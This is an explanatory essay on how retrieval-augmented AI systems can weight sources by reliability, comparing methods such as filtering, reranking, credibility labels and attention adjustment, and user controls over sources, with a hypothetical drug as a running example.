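A source's reliability differs by subject. A newspaper might be right in 95 of 100 claims about local politics but only 12 of 20 about medicine. Its overall accuracy would be 89%, which gives it a weight of 2.11 by the logarithmic formula. For a medical question, such as one about Relomine, its weight should be 0.41. Scoring each subject separately fixes this but leaves less evidence for each score. With only 20 medical claims, the newspaper's true accuracy on medicine could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

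Reliability also changes over time, as outlets are sold, lose their specialists or improve their checking. RA-RAG needs regular rescoring to follow such changes. Hwang and colleagues point out that a trusted account could suddenly spread falsehoods after someone hacks it. The account's good record is most useful to an impostor just after the takeover, before the score reflects the new claims. Giving recent claims more weight makes a score react faster, but also makes it depend on fewer claims.

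A source's record of accuracy does not measure slant, even if the record is perfect, up to date and specific to one subject. Truth discovery would raise the score of the researchers behind the company-funded article on Relomine, because the regulator's assessment contains the same twelve-week result. A user who checked the figure of 1.5 days would report the answer as correct. TrustPropRAG would probably link the article and the assessment as supporting each other and move their scores closer together.

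All these scores count only the claims a source made, so they miss what it left out. Suppose a trial measured ten outcomes, six of which favoured the drug, and an article correctly reports only those six. Its accuracy is 100%, although it covers only 60% of the results.

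## How are reliability scores built into the answer, and how well does it work?

Developers can use reliability scores at several stages. The software can exclude low-scoring sources, rank their passages lower, or label the passages in the context. Developers with access to the model itself can also train it to use the labels or change how much attention it gives each document. Methods that act early tend to be simpler, but a wrong score does more damage because it can remove a document altogether.

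### Excluding sources

The simplest method is a filter that drops every source below a threshold. In the AuthorityBench test, models answered more accurately when they read only the page from the site they had rated highest. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B's accuracy was 77% with that page, compared with 60% with the most useful page and 52% with the page most relevant to the question. The improvement therefore came from the choice of source and not from the shorter context.

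A strict filter reduces the number of questions a system can answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks, Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once from the open web. Five social science students who knew the subject reviewed most of the answers.

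Answers from the approved articles addressed the question in 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for answers from the web. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they didn't cover a subject, the model's output usually indicated this. When an answer addressed the question, the reviewers judged it fit to publish after minor edits 87% of the time if it came from the approved articles and 72% of the time if it came from the web. They objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they considered it untrustworthy. The reviewers could see which kind of source each answer used, so their expectations may have influenced these judgments.

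Asking a model to prefer certain sources has a much weaker effect than filtering. In a separate test, including a list of trusted sites in the web search instructions raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants to exclude all other sites has to block them in the search software.

Small technical details also changed which sources the model cited. In 287 answers, the original web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The version in the separate test cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, although the two versions differed mainly in when they ran and how they formatted citations.

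### Reranking by reliability

Reranking keeps every source in the corpus but moves weak ones down the list. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple rule:

score = similarity × λ(source)

Here λ(source) is a weight for the type of source. The two researchers set the weights by judgment:

| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
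| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 and a reliability score of 0.5 gets 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. It ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.60 and a reliability score of 0.9, which gets 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. The software scores the 15 passages closest to the question this way and keeps the best five, because reordering only the closest five would leave the same passages in the context.

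The test used ten questions and 120 health documents. Precision, the share of the top five results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 of the 50 results across the ten questions. But a document counted as relevant if it was on topic, regardless of its author or accuracy. The increase suggests that the better-rated documents in this small corpus were also more often on topic.

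The corpus also contained ten planted documents with false medical claims, which test reliability more directly. They took 16 of the 50 places without the weights and 14 with them, though their number rose for two of the ten questions. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the weights pushed down sound documents from other low-rated sources, letting the planted ones move up. This could happen because "unknown" has a lower weight than "user-generated". For example, a sound page of unknown origin with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.28, while a planted user post with a similarity of 0.75 would score 0.30.

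The same rule can keep the system from using a correct document from an unrated source. Suppose an independent clinic followed its Relomine patients for six months and published the results on its own website. Nobody has rated the site, so its weight is 0.35. Even with a similarity of 0.95 to a question about long-term use, the page scores only 0.33. Any government page with a similarity above 0.37 would outrank it, including one about migraines in general.

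Weights that are closer together would be fairer to unrated sources but would improve precision less. On four of the questions, precision was 0.50 without weights, 0.80 with the weights in the table, and 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights were 0.25 apart.

The rule also depends on software being able to recognise a weak source from its metadata, the information attached to a document about its type and origin. Someone who plants false documents can misstate that information. When the researchers gave planted documents the labels of better sources, the weights were less effective at keeping them out.

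### Labels in the context

A developer can also leave the passages in place and tell the model about their sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues compared this with filtering and reranking on CONFACT, a 2025 dataset of claims on which web pages disagree. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake, while the Iranian agency Mehr News repeated the claim.

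The team took claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, turned each one into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results in September 2024. They kept 611 claims for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

Ge and colleagues took information about the sources from Media Bias/Fact Check and used it in three ways. The filter removed pages from sources with low credibility. The reranker added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score:

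score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. To use the information in the context, the software placed a description of the source's record next to each passage.

The correct answer is no for 82% of the 287 claims, so a system that always answered no would be 82% accurate. The table therefore gives macro-F1, which counts performance on the "yes" and "no" claims equally. Always answering no would score about 45 on macro-F1.

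| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filter | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Reranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Descriptions in the context | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

The descriptions helped all three models a little, the filter made almost no difference, and reranking made every model worse. Ge and colleagues point out that the most credible source may not have the most relevant evidence. This is a bigger problem when the credibility and relevance scores are added than when they are multiplied, because a barely relevant passage can still get a high total. The descriptions may also help more because a single number leaves out much of the information they give about a source.

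Descriptions worked better for two of the models when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Mistral's score then rose from 68.0 to 72.4 and Qwen's from 64.3 to 67.8, while Llama's rose by less than a point. People gained little from the same information. In a small test, four researchers were 49% accurate without the descriptions and 50% accurate with them.

Short labels had mixed effects on older models. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled each document as high, medium or low credibility. The labels helped ChatGPT on most tests, but Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 31% to 18% on one set of questions that required combining several documents. Replacing the three levels with scores from 0 to 9 lowered accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

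The next generation of models seems to have used credibility scores better. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models four sound documents and one false one, each with a perfectly accurate score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1% but raised Llama 3 8B's from 36.8% to 53.5%.

Other features of the context can outweigh a label, though. Schuster and colleagues found that showing a social media claim twice reversed models' preference for a government source. Asking a model to judge the documents itself may not add much. When Liu and colleagues had a model assess the documents' trustworthiness before gpt-oss-20b answered again, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

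### Training a model to use labels

Pan and colleagues responded to the weak results with labels by training models to use them, a method they call *credibility-aware generation*. The training examples come from existing sets of questions with known answers:

1. A retriever scores how well each document or sentence fits the question, and the software converts the score into a label of high, medium or low credibility.
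2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled texts and the correct answer. It writes an explanation of the answer that takes both the content and the labels into account.
3. The model trains on these explanations in place of the original answers, so it learns to base its reasoning on texts with a high label.

Because the training labels reflect relevance, the model learns to rely on any source with a high label without learning what makes a source credible. So a developer can later base the labels on something else without retraining the model.

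For the tests, Pan and colleagues also took a document's age and source into account:

credibility = min(max(relevance − age penalty, 1), source reliability)

Relevance and source reliability each range from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and a document loses one level for each set period since its publication. The formula takes the lower of the two values, so a highly relevant article from an unreliable source gets a low label.

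One test had 321 questions about the news, and most of the documents were out of date or irrelevant. With labels, Llama 2 7B answered 48.6% correctly before training and 82.6% after. A second copy, trained on the same questions but without labels or explanations, reached 58.9%. So about ten points of the gain came from practice at answering questions, and the rest came from the labels and explanations together.

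In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the news, and three out of four articles were fake. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 61.3% after training. The labels in this test were perfect because the team had generated the fake articles and knew which to mark as low.

Labels are rarely that good in practice, and their quality was a major limit on the trained Llama 2 7B's accuracy. On three other sets of questions, replacing the retriever's labels with correct ones raised the model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 points. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 62.6%.

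### Changing the model's attention

Deng and colleagues' method, CrAM, needs no training and works inside the model. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every token so far a weight, called *attention*, that determines how much the token contributes to the next calculation. Each of the model's *attention heads* calculates its own set of weights, which add up to 1. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads.

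CrAM first converts the documents' credibility scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention on each token by the adjusted score of its document and rescales the results so they add up to 1 again. The question and the instructions keep a score of 1.

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the newspaper story on Relomine, 0.3 to the regulator's assessment and 0.2 to the question. If the story has the lower score of the two documents, CrAM multiplies these weights by 0, 1 and 1. The remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0.6 for the assessment and 0.4 for the question. The story no longer has direct influence through this head.

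Changing every head can harm the model, so CrAM looks for those that contribute most to wrong answers. The researchers used 100 practice questions, each with one false document:

1. They measured the probability that the model would give the false document's answer.
2. They reduced the attention on that document in a single head and measured the probability again. The drop shows how much the head contributed to the error.
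3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by their average drop. They used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change.

The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with four sound documents and a false one. The scores were either perfect or came from GPT-3.5. (For exclusion, the figure under perfect scores is the model's accuracy with only the four sound documents.)

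| Method | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores not used | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Scores in the context | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Exclusion | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 |

The model answered 55.7% of questions correctly with no documents, and did worse when given four sound documents and one false one. CrAM removed nearly all of the harm caused by the false document. When it changed every attention head instead of the selected ones, accuracy with perfect reliability scores was only 51.5%.

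CrAM had no real advantage over deleting the false document when the scores were perfect. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points across all three models and both question sets tested. Deletion completely removes a document that was scored wrongly, while CrAM leaves it some influence.

However, CrAM can also suppress good documents, because it adjusts their scores relative to each other. If three documents score 10, 9 and 8 out of 10, their adjusted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The last one loses all its attention in the selected heads, although its original score was nearly as high as the others.

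### Later methods and a second comparison

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores both as labels and to change the model's attention. A document scores high if its meaning is close to that of the other documents. When the scores are used as labels, the model answers the same question several times, each time with scores from a different embedder, and the method keeps the answer most similar to the rest. Labels gave more accurate answers than changing the attention in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. Some of this advantage may come from choosing among several answers, which also makes the method slower. Like truth discovery, CrEst can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, because its scores depend on agreement.

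*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into three-part entries like those in a knowledge graph. A language model then rates from 0 to 10 whether the things in an entry exist and whether the relationship between them is real. The system combines this rating with the entry's similarity to the question and links the best entries into a chain of reasoning. A true statement can therefore be kept even if its document also contains false ones.

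The ratings depend on what the language model already knows. That helps with well-known facts, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but the model would have no basis for rating a claim about a new drug like Relomine. The entries can also lose details such as the length of a trial, as they do in a knowledge graph.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones in August 2026, using questions that require several facts. Each question came with 10 or 20 ordinary documents and a false one. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3 8B answered correctly on HotpotQA, one of the three sets of questions:

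| Method | Perfect scores | Scores from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4 | 40.3 |

Every method lost more than ten points when a language model supplied the scores, so the quality of the scores mattered more here than the choice among these methods. CrAM also lost its advantage over exclusion. With these scores, it did worse than exclusion in seven of nine comparisons, covering three models and three sets of questions, and better in one. This may be partly because CrAM uses relative scores. With ten or more documents, it reduces attention on every document that scores below the best one, whereas exclusion doesn't reduce attention on any document above its threshold.

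Jiang and colleagues also tested labels, but those results are hard to trust. On two of the three question sets, labels and exclusion have identical scores to two decimal places for all three models, which is unlikely if the models read the false documents in one case and not the other.

### Choosing a method

The methods make different demands on the developer and fail in different ways:

| Method | Cost | Access to the model | What the reader can see | If a good source has a low score |
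|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Very low | None | Nothing, unless the system lists what it removed | The model never sees it |
| Reranking | Very low | None | Nothing, unless the system shows the weights | It may not reach the context |
| Labels | A longer context | None | The labels, if the system shows them, but not their effect | The model can still use it |
| Training | Training data and a training run | The ability to retrain the model | The labels, but not their effect | The model has learned to discount it |
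| Attention | Practice questions and modified software | Full access while it answers | Nothing, unless the system shows the scores | It loses some or all of its influence |

A developer who uses a commercial model through its maker's servers usually can't change the model's attention, so the options are filters, reranking, labels and sometimes training. Of these, filters are safest when the reason for a low score is clear, as with a retracted paper or an outdated page. In Pan and colleagues' test on recent news, ChatGPT answered 76.9% of the questions correctly when the software discarded documents with a low label, and 67.3% when it kept and labelled them. On HotpotQA, where the labels were only rough estimates of relevance, discarding did worse, with 37.2% correct compared with 42.2% for keeping and labelling.

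A system can make exclusion and reranking visible by listing the documents it removed or moved down, with their scores. Readers could then notice that the clinic's six-month results on Relomine were missing and object to the score. A list of labels is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the labels affected the model's answer.

Most of the experiments with training and attention used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current commercial systems. The tests are also too easy in that the documents with low scores were mostly false or irrelevant, so a model that followed every label would do well.

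The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. Each question would appear three times, with a genuine update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. The test would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't, to distinguish a model that assesses its sources from one that changes its answer too readily.

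### Why weighting by accuracy can increase slant

All these methods shift influence towards sources with higher scores. If the scores measure accuracy well, the answer should contain fewer errors. Its slant may stay the same or grow, because a score for accuracy doesn't reflect what a source leaves out.

A system might find six accurate passages about Relomine, each with a similarity of 0.80 to the question. Three come from company-funded journal articles and report the benefit after twelve weeks. The other three come from a patients' organisation, a doctor's blog and an online forum, and describe the dizziness and the loss of effect after six months. If the system has room for four passages and picks them at random, it will select two from each group on average.

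With the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used, each journal article scores 0.76, the organisation's report 0.56, the blog 0.40 and the forum 0.32. The four places therefore go to the three articles and the report. None of the documents contained false statements, so the weights did not remove any. If a favourable document counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the average bias of the documents rises from 0 to 0.5. In the linear model by Kim and colleagues, a system with a sensitivity of 0.6 would then shift its answers by 0.3 in favour of the drug.

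The slant grows in this example because the company can pay for the kind of publication that gets a high weight. The same rule would tilt the answer against the drug if the best-rated sources were critical of it, and would leave the slant about the same on average if ratings were unrelated to viewpoint. In the Icelandic test, the list of trusted sites barely changed the political profile of the cited news outlets' audiences. But the list had so little effect on the citations that this result is weak evidence of what a stronger rule would do.

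Labels can also increase slant if they measure something other than accuracy. Pan and colleagues suggest that a system could personalise its answers by giving high credibility labels to documents that match the user's profile. This seems harmless for holiday recommendations, but on a political question it would lead the model to rely on documents the user already agrees with.

Einarsson and colleagues observe that checking sources one at a time can't solve the problem, because every source may pass while the answer presents only one side. They propose checking the answer's balance separately. FARO could correct a lean toward one of two sides, but only if each document is labeled with the side it takes. On the Relomine question, a developer could instead reserve one place in the context for a source with no stake in the drug, regardless of the source's score. This would help only if that source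 reported what happened after six months.

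## How much control can users have over which sources count?

When a developer gives blogs half the weight of journals, that choice applies to everyone who uses the system. Some products let users choose for themselves, but their settings differ in strength. A setting may exclude a source entirely, so the search tool can't return it. It may instead reorder the results to make some sources more likely to appear. A plain instruction to use certain sources is weaker, because the model can ignore it.

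### What the settings do

The strictest option is to have the system answer only from documents the user supplies, as Google's NotebookLM does. A user who uploads only the company-funded article on Relomine will still get an answer with that article's omissions. The model can also still draw on what it learned in training.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build products on Claude, describes two ways to restrict web searches. A developer can list the only sites that a search may return or the sites that it must never return, but can't combine the two lists. The lists exclude sources but don't ensure that Claude uses the remaining ones, because Claude decides whether to search and answers from what it learned in training when the request concerns established facts. For example, a list containing only the medicines regulator's site doesn't guarantee that an answer about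 migraines comes from the regulator. In newer versions of the tool, Claude also writes code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the context, which further narrows the developer's selection.

By default, the developer receives the address and title of each result, and every citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. That is enough to quote the twelve-week result on Relomine, but probably not the funding statement as well. Users see only what the developer passes on.

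Google offers users a milder setting called Preferred Sources. The sites a user picks appear more often in Top Stories, the news box in search results, or in a section of their own (Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*). Other sites still appear. In May 2026, Google extended the feature to its AI-written answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode, to make links from chosen sites easier to spot (Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*). The effect is weaker there. Google tells website owners that the setting makes their pages more likely to appear in Top Stories, but that in AI answers the pages "can be highlighted" with a badge.

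Users of the feature had selected over 200,000 sites by the end of April, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026), and more than 600,000 by August, according to Loew's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (2026). Google also reports that readers are twice as likely to click on a site's links after marking it as preferred. Readers tend to mark sites they already like, so the feature may not have caused all of that increase.

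Users cannot select every site. Google accepts whole domains and subdomains but not a section such as example.com/blog, and sites without regular updates may be missing, according to its help page. Users might therefore be unable to select the site of a clinic that published its six-month Relomine results there but rarely updates it.

Two smaller search engines give users finer control over lists of links. Kagi's users can block, lower or raise a site, or pin it to the top. Brave's Goggles are sets of rules that anyone can write and share, and a rule can boost, lower or remove the pages it matches.

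| Setting | Effect on sources | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents only | Excludes all others | The full list of documents |
| Allowed or blocked sites | Excludes | The citations, if the developer shows them |
| Kagi's rankings and Brave's Goggles | Exclude or reorder | The changed list of links |
| Preferred Sources in Top Stories | Reorders | Chosen sites, with a badge |
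| Preferred Sources in AI answers | Marks links | A badge on some links |
| A plain instruction | Requests | The citations, if the model gives any |

### Do models keep to a list?

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, tested instructions alone. They gave three small commercial models 12 political statements, such as a false claim that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of cars on American roads. Each model had to support or refute the statement with headlines from ten named outlets, including Fox News, the BBC and *The New York Times*, and then write a persuasive summary. The team repeated this 160 times per statement, producing 1,920 summaries per model.

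Gemini named none of the ten outlets in 99.4% of its summaries. This doesn't mean that it cited other sources 99.4% of the time, because most of its attempts lacked a source or a headline altogether. The table separates the two failures. (The writer calculated the last two columns from the paper's counts.)

| Model | Named none of the ten outlets (%) | Gave an attribution outside the list (%) | Headlines with no similar real one (%) |
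|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24.9 | 8.8 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.4 | 17.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5 | 37.0 | 99.4 |

GPT-4o mini followed the list of outlets best, but it seems to have invented nearly all the headlines it attributed to them. The search used to check the headlines may have missed some real articles, but hardly enough to change this finding. The paper doesn't describe giving the models a search tool, so they probably had to recall articles from memory. An answer can therefore name the right outlets without using anything they published.

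A newer model did far better with a search filter backing up the request. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. Software restricted one chatbot's searches to left-leaning outlets and the other's to right-leaning ones. The prompt also asked for at least three sources from the permitted group, and 93.8% of first answers complied where this rule applied. The filter explains much of this compliance, because it left the model little else to cite. A list of trusted sites had much less effect in the Icelandic test, where it was only a request.

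### What people do with citations

Users can check whether a system followed their list by looking at its citations, but simply seeing citations can raise their trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant pages or random ones that had come up for other people's questions.

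People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The researchers found the relevant pages by searching Google after GPT-4 had written the answer, so the pages were not the model's sources.

The experiment is also known for finding that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The researchers counted a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, although the essay *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* says these people opened the citations. People checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. The link with lower trust is a correlation, and Ding and colleagues expected it because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check. Answers whose random citations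 someone had checked scored 7.55 on average, and answers without citations scored 7.73, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Showing source details in full draws attention to them but produces few clicks. In He and Liu's (2025) study, *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, 394 people questioned a chatbot about a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. On average, people moved the mouse over the source details about 25 times when these appeared in full below or beside the answer, but only four or five times when they were hidden until requested. With every design, people clicked through to less than one source on average.

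Showing sources beside the text also moved people's opinions further towards agreement than showing no sources did. This was one of twelve comparisons of opinions, interest and knowledge, so it could be a chance result. If the effect is real, a display meant to help readers check an answer may also make the answer more persuasive to readers who never check it.

### Does a chatbot narrow the search?

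The question a user types also determines which sources count, because the system retrieves passages that match it. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared how people query a search engine and a chatbot. Both used the same documents, 47 for each of three disputed policies, with nearly equal numbers for and against. The 115 participants each made at least three queries about one policy.

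The researchers subtracted the number of queries that went against a person's existing view from the number that favoured it, then divided by the total number of queries, so three queries in favour and two against would score 20%. The average was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with a chatbot that cited its sources. People wrote to the chatbot in longer, more opinionated sentences, which may explain part of the gap.

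The effect on opinions was less clear. The groups did not differ in how far their stated attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were. But when participants read two new articles afterwards, chatbot users favoured the one they already agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, and search engine users by 0.8.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a biased chatbot, which drew on the neutral documents and those from one side, with a prompt favouring that side. When the chatbot shared the user's view, the score for one-sided queries rose to 42.9%, yet these users didn't rate their chatbot as significantly more biased than users of the neutral version did. A chatbot that opposed the user's view barely changed the queries (12.3%) but led to somewhat more balanced essays. A user who allows only outlets they agree with is creating something close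 to the chatbot that shared the user's view.

People narrow their searches even without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who thought caffeine was healthy, for example, were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits. The correlations between belief and search term were modest, from 0.13 to 0.34. Few people said they had been looking for confirmation.

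The wording of a query affected what people believed and did. Among Dutch students told to search for the benefits of caffeine, 52% chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks. ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions also shifted people's beliefs, even though the answers mentioned the other side.

Asking users to correct for this themselves had limited success. A second search did not help, but when people considered beforehand what the opposite search might have shown, the gap in beliefs between the two groups shrank from 1.67 points to 0.87. Changing the system was more effective. Leung and Urminsky had a chatbot answer people's own questions about age and thinking ability with either the most relevant answer or a balanced one. The balanced answers led to different beliefs, and people found them just as useful and relevant.

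Different beliefs are not necessarily more accurate. Leung told Biz New Orleans that the team still needs to find out when broader results could expose people to more inaccurate content.

Using fewer websites isn't always harmful either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT users visited fewer outside sites than Google users but did equally well at picking the best of several options. The outcome may depend on whether people know what there is to find. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for live events in which people took longer and did worse with a chat box alone than with ordinary filters. They did about as well with both together as with filters alone. With only a chat box, people had to guess which events were available, and their results depended on those guesses. A menu of available sources could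 similarly show a user who asks only about Relomine's benefits that the regulator has published an assessment.

### A shared record of claims

A list of permitted sites excludes documents from other sites before the model reads them, so the user never learns what they contain. Eric Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models* (updated July 2025) instead proposes keeping the documents' claims and letting people examine them from different perspectives.

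Drexler imagines AI systems that gather all public information and store it as lists of numbers representing meaning, similar to those an embedder produces. The store would record each item's sources, along with the evidence for each claim, the disputes about it and the reasoning that led to it. The systems would keep refining the store based on where claims came from, how widely people agree on them and especially *consilience*, the convergence of evidence from independent and unrelated sources. Language models would draw on the store to present particular views. He expects several competing stores, which would prevent one faulty store from misleading everyone.

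The record would represent what people claim to know and the support for it, without having to decide what is true. Drexler concludes that "Impartial representation bends toward truth," citing how little flat-earth theories have to show compared with the broad and deep science that measures the Earth's shape.

That holds for the Earth's shape because many people have measured it independently and published their results. Copied claims are a harder case. Suppose 40 websites repeat the newspaper's claim that Relomine cuts migraines in half, while the journal article and the regulator's assessment give the correct, smaller figure. Counting documents impartially would favour the false claim by 40 to two. Tracing their origins would show that all 42 documents go back to one trial, whose data support the smaller figure. Drexler's design could therefore correct the error, but only if the system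 can still connect each copy to its origin, because reworded copies without links would look like independent support.

One-sided publication is harder still, because every item in the record may be genuine. Suppose six of 12 separate trials of a drug found a benefit. If its maker publishes those six but only two of the others, six of the eight published trials, or 75%, support the drug. Even an impartial record of the published evidence would give that figure, although the true share is 50%.

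Drexler wants the record to show what is unknown as well as what is known, which could help. If a public register lists all 12 trials, the record can show that four results are missing. Without a register or a leak, nothing in the record reveals the gap. Impartiality therefore favours the truth where people investigate independently and publish what they find, but it can't replace research that nobody did or published.

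Drexler also points out that language models from American, European and Chinese companies give similar answers to most factual questions, which he attributes to varied information about the same world. Overlapping training text could also explain the agreement. The models agree less on subjects where a government has a stake, as NewsGuard's audit of Chinese and Western chatbots showed.

The main advantage for users would be that they could weight sources differently while still drawing on the same evidence. For example, two people could discount different sources and still look up the same entry on Relomine. Much of this advantage would disappear if each person chose a competing record that suited their views.

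### Who should set the weights?

Users may give a source more weight because it is often right, or because its subject matters to them. A lorry driver with migraines may care more about dizziness than about 1.5 extra good days a month, and so has good reason to want the patients' forum near the top. No rating company or AI provider can decide that preference for the driver. This is the best argument for user control, along with the lack of any authority that people with different values all accept. But the driver's priorities don't affect whether the newspaper read the trial's chart correctly.

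Users who set both kinds of weight can end up confirming what they already think. When He and colleagues let 293 Americans pick one of the two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of its outlets, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Choosing sources for their conclusions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose six independent sources are each right 60% of the time, and four of them report that a treatment works while two report that it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely at first, the odds that it works are:

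(0.6 / 0.4)⁴⁻² = 2.25 : 1, or 69%

Someone who consults only the four favourable sources would calculate:

(0.6 / 0.4)⁴ = 5.06 : 1, or 84%

Supporters of user control can also cite the same experiments. Both chatbots judged most headlines correctly, the left-leaning one 88% to 91% of the time and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%. Their correct verdicts moved people's trust in the headlines in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. Partisan choices therefore did little damage here. But both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often look up the answer. And when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

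Providers have their own claim to decide how much each source counts, because someone must choose the default and many users will never change it. People in these experiments rarely opened a source, and the studies by Leung and Urminsky suggest that changing the system works better than advising users. A provider can also remove a retracted paper for everyone, including people who don't know about the retraction.

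In several of the studies that support this argument, people unknowingly received results for search terms they had not typed. They rated these results as no less useful than results for their own terms. A provider could use the same method to favour an advertiser or a government, and satisfied users would not notice. He and colleagues are also concerned that a few companies own the leading models and that whoever configures them could gain great influence over public debate.

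Outside raters would divide this power. They can publish their criteria, correct mistakes in public and compete with one another, and a user could choose a rater much as Brave's users choose a Goggle. The raters' disputes over fairness would continue, but users could switch raters. The more serious objection is that ratings favour institutions. Patients on Relomine may report dizziness in a forum months before a regulator does, and a system that gives forums little weight would suppress the earliest warning. More generally, people without a journal, agency or newspaper behind them would be heard last, even on subjects they know at first hand.

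Defenders of ratings can answer that an unknown page may come from an impostor, and that giving every page full weight would reward whoever publishes the most. Both points are sound, and a system could partly address them by rating each source separately for each kind of claim. A patient is a good source on whether a drug made her dizzy, but a poor one on whether it works better than a placebo. The system could treat many separate first-hand reports as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, but it would still have to detect invented patients.

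These arguments support dividing the decision among users, raters and providers. Users are best placed to decide which outcomes matter to them, while raters with published criteria can judge accuracy. Providers can apply those judgements by default and let users change them. Users would also need to see how their choices affected the answer, which a system could show by answering twice, once with the user's list and once without it. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so repeating a question that takes three searches would add three cents, plus the cost of the text the model reads and writes. Answers also vary by chance, so a small difference would mean little. But if only the answer without the list mentioned that Relomine's effect had almost disappeared after six months, the user would know what to look for in the sources they had excluded.
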